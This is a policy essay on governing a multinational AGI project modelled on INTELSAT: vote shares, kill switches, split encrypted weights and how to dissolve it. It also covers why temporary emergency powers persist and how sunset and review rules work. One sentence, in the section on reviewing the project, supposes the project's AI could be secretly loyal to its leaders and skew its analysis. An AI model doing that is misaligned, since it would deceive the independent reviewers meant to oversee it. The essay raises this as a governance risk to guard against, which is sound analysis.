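### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

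Forethought's 2026 proposal would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to build rival systems. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

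The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Member countries would need its permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. Countries that built advanced AI without permission would lose access to AI-related trade, so the project would also have power over non-member countries.

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but Forethought's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, or nobody had bought it yet, countries would hold only 77% of the shares. Counting only those shares, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone. Requiring six of the nine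 founders to agree would prevent this, so the treaty itself should include that rule.

The plan also includes physical protection against an American takeover. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

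The arrangement would be temporary in the same sense as INTELSAT's. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the draft has no rule for what happens if they don't agree, and no procedure for dissolving the project. The interim terms would presumably continue, which would benefit the member that already had a majority.

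### When the leader no longer needs its partners

INTELSAT's partners had bargaining power because a global network was worth little without them. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 units a year and the leader's share falls from 61 to 40 under new terms. If its partners would leave rather than keep the old terms, the leader should accept the new ones as long as going alone is worth less than 40. Going alone was probably worth less than that for a satellite network with no foreign ground stations. But an AI system can do valuable work in its owner's country without any foreign agreement, so going alone might be worth 90.

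The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought notes that ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, supply parts of the chipmaking process that nobody else can. If those countries threatened to cut off supplies, the United States would have a strong reason to negotiate. But a country with enough chips could keep using them after a cutoff, and AGI could replace the foreign researchers it once needed. AGI might also give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no group of rivals could resist it. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse the INTELSAT bargain if it expected its dominance to grow. It leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such an advantage.

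This makes the proposed deadline look too late. Suppose that, in each year after AGI arrives, there is a 30% chance that the leading country stops needing its partners. The chance that the partners still have bargaining power is then 70% after one year, but only 17% after five. They would do better to negotiate permanent terms before AGI, for instance when AI systems first do most of the project's own research, with a fixed date as a backstop.

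The members could also improve on INTELSAT by changing what happens if talks fail. The American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40% on the deadline unless the other founders agreed to keep it higher. The project could continue its safety work, but the country would no longer gain by stalling. The United States might refuse to join on these terms, and its allies would have to decide whether a project with weaker protection was better than none. An automatic change in votes would also have little effect on a government willing to seize the data centers.

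### What dissolving the project would require

If the members decided to end the project, they would first have to account for every copy of its models, because deleting the files in the official data centers would not prove that nobody had kept a backup. Splitting the encrypted weights among nine founders would help. If any four destroyed their parts, the remaining five could not decrypt a stored model, and the American government could not prevent this. But a model in daily use has to run in decrypted form, and someone with enough control over the machines might copy it.

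Destroying the models would also deprive people of useful AI. The members could instead give the weights to several companies, which would end the monopoly but make theft and misuse more likely. They might destroy the most dangerous models and share the rest, if they trusted the tests used to identify the dangerous ones.

Members could keep ownership of the chips and buildings in their own countries and lease them to the project until a set date. Ending the leases would return half the computing power to countries other than the United States without moving any chips. The kill switches could also stop the machines in the United States, but only if nobody had disabled them.

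The project could borrow its researchers from companies and universities for fixed terms, with a guaranteed job to return to and no ban on working for competitors. When they left, they would inevitably take what they had learned with them, which would help new competitors get started but could also spread dangerous knowledge.

The ban on outside training runs could expire by law on the same day as the leases, but competitors would still start far behind. If the project had trained models with 10<sup>29</sup> operations while everyone else stayed below 10<sup>27</sup>, competitors' largest runs would have been at least a hundred times smaller. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making a leading developer sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If the central developer did this throughout the project, competitors would never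 be too far behind to take over, but recent models would be stored in more places from which they could be stolen.

Members would also need the right to use the project's inventions. INTELSAT's interim rules let every member use inventions from its new contracts without royalties, but only for equipment in INTELSAT's own system. A temporary AI project would have to let members use its inventions in competing systems, perhaps with exceptions for the most dangerous methods.

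All this assumes that someone other than the project's leaders decides whether the project should end. INTELSAT's committee wrote the report on its own future, but the report had to represent all shades of opinion. A conference of governments then made the decision. The 1971 agreement required reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world before the members chose a permanent management structure. Reviewers of an AI project would need at least as much independence. The project's leaders should not choose, pay or dismiss them. The reviewers also should not rely on the project's AI to analyze the evidence, because the AI might be secretly loyal to the leaders.

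| Step | What members can arrange in advance | What still needs the project's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying or sharing weights | Divided encryption keys, a register of copies | Disclosing unofficial copies and models in use |
| Returning chips | Leases that expire, sites in several countries | Giving up sites in the leading country |
| Dispersing staff | Fixed terms, guaranteed jobs elsewhere | Letting key people leave |
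| Ending exclusive rights | Automatic expiry, regular sales of older models | Sharing its newest methods |
| Reviewing the project | Independent reviewers with their own budget | Full access to models and records |

The arrangements in the middle column work best if members test them while the project is still weak enough to need their cooperation. Members could run a yearly exercise in which a foreign leader uses a kill switch and an outside company takes over a recent model, and treat any refusal to take part as an early warning.

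Dissolving the project abruptly could restart the race it was set up to prevent, with several companies now using its methods. Members could reduce this danger by ending the monopoly but keeping a separate body to approve the largest training runs, an approach Davidson and Hadshar suggest for governing several projects. They also describe a smaller central project that would do only the basic training and safety testing of models, while private companies adapted the models and sold access. Those companies would already have staff, customers and experience with recent models, so there would be much less to rebuild if the central project ended.

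## What made some measures end and others persist

Expiry dates worked best when someone outside the organization using a power could refuse to renew it, and when few people still relied on the power. Most of the twenty measures in the table had one of six outcomes: ended, narrowed, renewed unchanged, made permanent, replaced, or lapsed while needed. Australia's questioning warrants and France's camera software belong in a seventh category, "widened", because lawmakers expanded both when they renewed them.

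| Measure | Type | Who decided on renewal | If nobody acted | Activity after expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions | Surveillance | Congress | Lapse | Did not expire | Made permanent |
| Section 215 phone records | Surveillance | Congress | Lapse | Continued for six months | Narrowed |
| Last three temporary PATRIOT Act powers | Surveillance | Congress | Lapse | Continues in old investigations | Ended |
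| Section 702 | Surveillance | Congress | Lapse | Continues until March 2027 | Narrowed, then expired |
| US emergency of September 2001 | Emergency powers | President | Lapse | Did not expire | Renewed unchanged |
| British detention of foreign suspects | Detention | Parliament | Lapse | Continued in a milder form | Replaced |
| British 28-day detention | Detention | Parliament | Lapse | None | Ended |
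| British data act of 2014 | Surveillance | Parliament | Lapse | Continued under a new law | Made permanent |
| Canadian hearings and arrests (2007) | Questioning, detention | Parliament | Lapse | None | Ended until 2013 |
| Australian questioning warrants | Questioning | Parliament | Lapse | Did not expire | Widened |
| French state of emergency | Emergency powers | Parliament | Lapse | Continued in a milder form | Replaced |
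| French camera software | Surveillance | Parliament | Lapse | No legal basis for eight months | Widened |
| EU message scanning | Surveillance | EU Parliament and governments | Lapse | Four companies promised to continue | Ended or lapsed while needed (disputed) |
| US chemical plant rules | Safety rules | Congress | Lapse | Inspections stopped | Lapsed while needed |
| US cyber-sharing law | Legal protection | Congress | Lapse | Mostly continued | Lapsed while needed, then renewed unchanged |
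| GPT-2 staged release | Access restriction | OpenAI | Continuation | None | Ended |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards on a model | Anthropic | Continuation | No expiry date | In effect renewed unchanged |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos models | Access restriction | Anthropic | Continuation | No expiry date | Made permanent |
| New START | Arms limits | Both governments | Lapse | Russia promised restraint, without inspections | Lapsed while needed |
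| INTELSAT's interim terms | Central project | Member governments | Continuation | No expiry date | Replaced |

Only four of the twenty measures ended outright, and by then few people still relied on most of them. Canada had never used its powers, British police had stopped using the longer detention limit, and outsiders had already replicated GPT-2. The last three PATRIOT Act powers ended because Congress could not finish a bill to renew them.

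An expiry date does little to limit a power if whoever holds the power also decides whether to renew it, as the president does with the 2001 emergency. In 2022 the Cato Institute proposed giving that decision to Congress. A new national emergency would expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved it, and each further year would need another approval. This would help only if legislators were willing to refuse. Israel's parliament already votes every year on its state of emergency, and *Permanent Emergency* describes how those renewals became routine.

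### Why powers outlast their reasons

An organization that uses a power plans around it by hiring staff, training people and signing contracts. Its staff and contractors all lose something definite if the power ends. The people who would gain from its end are usually more numerous, but each gains less, and many don't know the power affects them.

Legislators also renew measures because they fear blame. Suppose a power is useless, and a legislator loses 1 unit of public support each time they renew it. If they voted to end it and an attack followed, they would lose 200 units. With a 1% chance of an attack, ending the power would lose them 2 units on average, so they renew it. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) describes similar pressure at the start of an emergency. After an attack that killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the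 victims' families that it was not serious enough to count as an emergency. An official who lifts a restriction on an AI model faces the same pressure, because the public will notice a misuse but not the research that the restriction prevented.

Secrecy makes a harmful power less likely to end, as the four secret renewals of the phone-records program show. It can also make a useful power harder to keep, because an agency that cannot publish its successes has trouble persuading a skeptical legislature. Australia's independent monitor avoided this problem by reading every questioning file in private and publishing a judgment.

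Once a government has paid for equipment and data, keeping a measure can be rational even if adopting it was not. Suppose a monitoring system costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, and produces benefits worth 8 a year. Over ten years it would cost 150 and return 80, so it isn't worth building. But if a government builds it in a panic, the 100 can't be recovered, and the system now returns 8 a year for 5. A sensible official would keep it running unless the harm to privacy is worth more than 3 a year. That harm is hard to quantify, so officials may leave it out of the calculation.

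Finally, putting many powers to a single vote helps the weakest of them persist. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency laws of all fifty American states and found that legislatures could only end a governor's whole state of emergency or leave it in place. Members who disliked one pandemic order but wanted to keep the rest had no good option, much like the Canadian members who could not amend the resolution in 2007.

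### The ratchet theory and its critics

In 1987 the economic historian Robert Higgs described the best-known version of the ratchet effect, based on the growth of the US government through two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, government grows slowly in normal times, expands suddenly in a crisis, stays large for a while, shrinks when the crisis passes, and then returns to slow growth from a higher level.

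A crisis has a ratchet effect if it leaves government larger than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose government's size is 100 and normally grows by 2% a year. A crisis raises it to 150, and after five years it has fallen back to 115. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet accounts for only about 5 of the 15 points of growth. If later growth were slow enough for government to return to the size it would have reached anyway, there would be no lasting ratchet.

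Higgs accepted that agencies and their clients resist cuts, but thought that changes in belief mattered more. People who lived under wartime controls found that many of the warnings about the controls had not come true. Officials got better at running the controls, but nobody was learning how to do without them. Higgs compared this to companies that use a machine heavily, learn how to improve it, and so come to prefer it even more. Similarly, an AI company that relies on vetting its customers could get better at vetting but learn less about safeguards that would let it serve everyone.

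Higgs also explained the sudden expansion by arguing that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. A conscript army looks cheaper than one of well-paid volunteers, but the conscripts bear the difference. If he is right, powers whose costs are hard to see should last longest.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but keep them from shrinking. They doubt that rational people would agree to emergency powers they expected to be permanent, and question whether a ratchet would be bad even if it existed. Posner and Vermeule find technology and demographic change more plausible causes of the growth in executive power than a series of emergencies. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

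Their objection about mechanisms is too strong. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so a permanent power is easier to keep than to repeal, and the monitoring system above persists even if everyone acts rationally. But they are right that this isn't always true, since an expiry date can reverse the advantage and powers did end in several countries. Some of the evidence also supports their point about technology. French cities were buying camera software before the Olympics gave them a legal reason to use it, and the NSA would probably have wanted more data in the 2000s even without the attacks.

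Vermeule (2008) asks whether executives get more authority in an emergency than rational legislators would have given them. Executives usually gain some, and after an attack the right amount of new authority may well be more than zero. In a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule had already suggested that people may support security measures because they have reassessed the harms involved, without panicking. By Vermeule's standard, a power that outlasts its expiry date is evidence of a ratchet only if a well-informed legislature would have ended it. That was true of the phone-records program. Britain's restrictions on terrorism suspects, which applied to two people in late 2025, are harder to judge.

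### The COVID-19 emergency as a counterexample

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that at least 125 national governments declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. If emergency powers always outlasted the crisis that prompted them, the pandemic should have produced the largest lasting expansion of government powers in decades.

Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* reviewed the emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies and found expiry dates in more than 90% of the countries. Most orders ran for 15 days to three months, but New Zealand's ran for seven days and Britain's for two years. Nearly all of these countries extended their orders. The extensions are weak evidence that emergency powers become permanent, because a government with a 15-day order has to renew it about two dozen times to cover one year.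 By the time of International IDEA's *Global democratic trends before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, governments had lifted half of the states of emergency they had declared.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) covers 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. Of these, 282 were still in force, while governments or courts had ended 34 binding or advisory measures. Sixteen of the 34 were temporary COVID-19 rules that ended with the emergency. The Philippines, for instance, let its emergency act expire in June 2020, three months after passing it, and bills to extend it did not pass.

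Excluding the pandemic rules, 18 of the 300 measures (6%) had ended. Abbas and colleagues found that expiry dates and compulsory reviews were rare outside public health, which may be part of the reason. The comparison is rough because many of the surviving laws are only two or three years old. Some public health measures have also persisted. By 2025 the collection included 89 instruments that addressed public health, and some of them are still valid, although officials do not actively enforce them. These laws can still frighten journalists, and a later government can start enforcing them again.

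Governments do not seem to have ended measures out of self-restraint. *This time is different?*, a 2021 study of many countries, found that governments declared emergencies mainly where doing so gave them more discretionary power, regardless of how severe the epidemic was. It also warned that some measures would probably outlast the pandemic.

Higgs's idea about hidden costs explains this better. Everyone could see the cost of closing schools and restaurants, and voters could follow hospital admissions and judge when the danger had passed. Officials were slower to give up an emergency that benefited them. Miller (2022), in *The State and Local Leaders Who Aren't Ready to Give Up Their Pandemic Power*, found American states keeping their emergency orders in April 2022, when restaurants and arenas were full again. State officials said they needed the orders to direct emergency funds and oversee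 hospitals.

AI measures would differ in how visible they are to the people they affect. A company shut out of the best models knows it and complains, as the cyber executives did in June, but people may never find out that an automated system is reading their messages. The danger from AI also has no obvious end, because models keep improving and their capabilities keep spreading.

### Five remedies and who could evade them

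In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a government could declare an emergency only after an actual attack, and that each short extension would need a larger majority in the legislature. Opposition parties would have privileged access to information about how the powers worked and could publish what they thought fit. If France's National Assembly had needed a simple majority for the first extension of its emergency, 60% for the second and 70% for the third, the second would have passed with 87%, but the third, with 46 votes to 20, would have fallen just short. The emergency would then have ended before the Nice attack, although more supporters would surely have turned up to vote if the result had been in doubt.

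Governments could evade a rising threshold for renewal by moving the powers into ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority. France did so in 2017 even though it had no rising threshold to evade. In the United States, a later Congress could also repeal the rule itself, and Tribe and Gudridge doubt that a statute can fix such thresholds for Congress. They object mainly to setting ordinary constitutional law aside during emergencies at all. They also argue that many of the most effective responses to terrorism are probably dull, constant work, for which Ackerman's proposed powers are too broad and too short-lived. That point applies even more to AI misuse. A rising threshold suits a danger that fades, but it would make a useful AI safeguard hardest to renew just as the models it covers became widespread.

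**Independent reviewers.** A reviewer with full access to the files can assess evidence that only the agency would otherwise see. The government can still ignore the advice, as Australia did for eight years over detention warrants, or cut the reviewer's budget and leave posts empty. The legislature could make this harder by refusing to vote on renewal until the review is public, and by voting separately on each recommendation. The government could then delay the review until the renewal deadline is close, so the reviewer should be able to publish without the government's permission.

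If only the authority to collect data expires, the agency keeps everything it has already gathered. A law could require the agency to encrypt the data with a key that a court holds and destroys on the expiry date. Agency staff could still preserve the data by copying it into reports beforehand or by training an AI model on it, since a model can retain part of what it learned from deleted records. Deletion can also destroy evidence of abuse, so an outside reviewer should keep the logs of who searched for what.

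**Separate votes on each power.** Weiss suggests giving state legislatures a fast way to approve a governor's emergency policies, modeled on the procedure Congress uses to review federal regulations. Legislators could then keep a hospital order and reject a curfew. Party leaders could evade this by putting all the renewals into a budget bill, and drafters could define a single "power" broadly enough to cover several. Separate votes could also end a safeguard while the power it limits continues, so a safeguard should last at least as long as that power. For example, Section 223 of the PATRIOT Act, which let people seek damages for privacy violations, could have expired while the surveillance it restrained went on.

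A court can decide whether the event has happened when a measure has a **trigger tied to an event**. *Holmes on Emergencies* describes "ex post sunsetting", a doctrine associated with the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He treated the existence and length of an emergency as questions of fact, so judges could find that the emergency had ended, and its powers with it, even if the legislature had set no end date. Someone has to bring a case first, and a government that controls the evidence can argue that the danger continues in ways it can't reveal. Outside the courts, whether the trigger can be evaded depends on who may declare that the event has happened.

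### Reviews that are slower than AI

Schrepel, a legal scholar, compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). Their reviews typically come every three to five years. Six of the eight use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let officials skip a review, and in all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. The AI Act does better than most because it requires yearly reviews of its banned and high-risk uses and lists technological breakthroughs as a reason to revise the law, but it does not require the Commission to then propose changes. Schrepel wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society to be able to start a review once a measurable threshold is crossed.

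If a measure becomes harmful at a random time between reviews, it stays in place for half the interval on average before anyone has to review it, which is 18 months for three-year reviews and 30 months for five-year reviews. Passing a new law then takes more time. If rivals caught up with each leading model in 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic predicted for Mythos Preview, they would do so three to six times between three-year reviews and five to ten times between five-year ones.

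That forecast is uncertain, and even if it proves right, a single episode of catching up does not establish a steady rate. Estimates based on longer trends also vary widely. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall 27-fold in three years. If the factor drops to 1.5, it will fall only about 3.4-fold. A threshold based on computing power might be badly out of date in the first case but still usable in the second, and lawmakers cannot know which to expect when they write the law.

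A law could have yearly reviews and a later expiry date, and let certain events bring the renewal decision forward. This would be better than more frequent expiry dates, because each extra deadline adds to the risk of an accidental lapse, as it did for the cyber-sharing law. Reviewers also need time to collect evidence, as the inspector general found when there was only one year of searches under the new Section 702 rules to study.

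### How aviation ties approval to events

Aviation regulators already use a rule of this kind for software. Engineers rely on software tools to build and check the programs that run an aircraft, and a standard called DO-330 sets out when such a tool must qualify again. According to Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, it distinguishes three situations:

- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged, the approval still holds.
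- If only the surroundings have changed, the approval holds if the applicant shows that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, it must qualify again, but an analysis of the change can limit how much has to be retested.

A change needs new approval only when it breaks the link between the tool's results and the safety requirements, however large or small the change is. An approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it should continue.

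An AI regulator could approve a model for certain users with certain safeguards. The approval would lapse if the developer retrained the model, weakened a safeguard, or connected the model to tools that let it act on other computers. Developers could evade this by splitting one large change into many small ones and claiming that each new version is equivalent to the previous one. The regulator would therefore have to compare the current model with the version it originally approved, not just with the previous version.

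The aviation method fits AI imperfectly. Certifiers trace each line of code to a requirement and expect the same input to give the same output, but a model's behavior comes from training and can vary between runs. Zietsman would therefore apply the rule to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its instructions and usage policies, which reviewers can check more easily. Each document would list the events that end its validity, a maximum time before the next check, and the person responsible for starting a check. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for writing such documents, and better documents would not prove that a model is safe. Combining events, a time limit and a named person is still a good template, because some events never happen and others go unreported.

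In aviation, the permission lapses by default, which protects the public from an unsafe tool. An AI restriction that should not become permanent needs the opposite default, in which the restriction lapses. For example, an access restriction could end 60 days after someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, unless the regulator shows that the restriction still prevents harm. An outside laboratory should compare the two models, because a regulator that wanted to keep the restriction might deny that they were equally capable.

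### Which way the cases push r, q and a

In the two-period example, r is the chance that a harmful measure ends after the first period, q is the chance that a useful one lapses, and a is the chance that adopting the measure late would still work. With even odds and equal stakes, a temporary measure is better than waiting only if r − q is greater than a.

The cases suggest a low r for monitoring, because its harms are hidden and the agencies that use it control most of the evidence. Disclosure and court rulings raised r more than expiry dates did. Surveillance agencies seldom lost a useful power entirely, which suggests a low q, although the EU's scanning rules lapsed without a continuation clause. The chance of successful late adoption, a, seems high. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and the British Parliament passed its data law in four days. Canada took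 six years to restore its powers, but its government lacked a majority for most of that time. Waiting is therefore more attractive for monitoring than for most other measures, unless one early failure could be catastrophic.

Access restrictions probably have a higher r than monitoring, because a company that loses sales has a reason to lift them and excluded customers complain. Anthropic's permanent access tiers are a reason not to set r too high. The same commercial pressure raises q, as the end of Anthropic's pause commitment suggests, and the chemical plant rules show that a legal duty on companies can end overnight. For a model whose weights are about to become public, a is close to zero, because no later restriction can reach the copies. Acting first makes the most sense here, and drafters should worry at least as much about losing the measure too early as about keeping it too long.

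Centralization has the weakest evidence, since INTELSAT is the only close comparison. INTELSAT's leading member gave up its majority, but three years late and while it still needed its partners. An AI project might not need partners, so r is probably lower than INTELSAT's history implies. A project with its own chips and staff would be unlikely to lapse by accident, which keeps q low, but one that depended on a treaty could collapse as New START did. The value of a is unknown. A government could take over the leading companies later, but by then foreign rivals might be too strong for a single project to end the race.

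### Why famous cases cannot give reliable rates

These findings indicate the direction of each effect but not its size, because people are more likely to write about temporary measures that cause trouble. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 temporary measures, of which 900 end and 100 persist. If researchers and journalists notice half of those that persist but only 1% of those that end, they will know of 50 that persisted and 9 that ended. They would conclude that about 85% of temporary measures persist, when the true figure is 10%.

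The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Small safety programs may lapse without anyone noticing because few of them, unlike the chemical program, have an official who counts the missed inspections. The attacks that a lapsed program would have prevented are also hard to identify.

The table also has fewer independent cases than entries. About a third of the entries stem from the attacks of September 2001, and the nine expiry dates that Congress set for the same few surveillance powers are closer to one case than to nine. Nearly all the national laws come from five wealthy democracies. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and most of those emergencies are not in the table.

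The collection of disinformation laws is a better model because its compilers searched country by country instead of starting from well-known failures. However, they could not verify the status of 42 of their 409 entries, and they searched mostly in English. To estimate r and q properly, researchers would need a list of every temporary measure a country adopted in a given period, drawn up before anyone knew how the measures would end.
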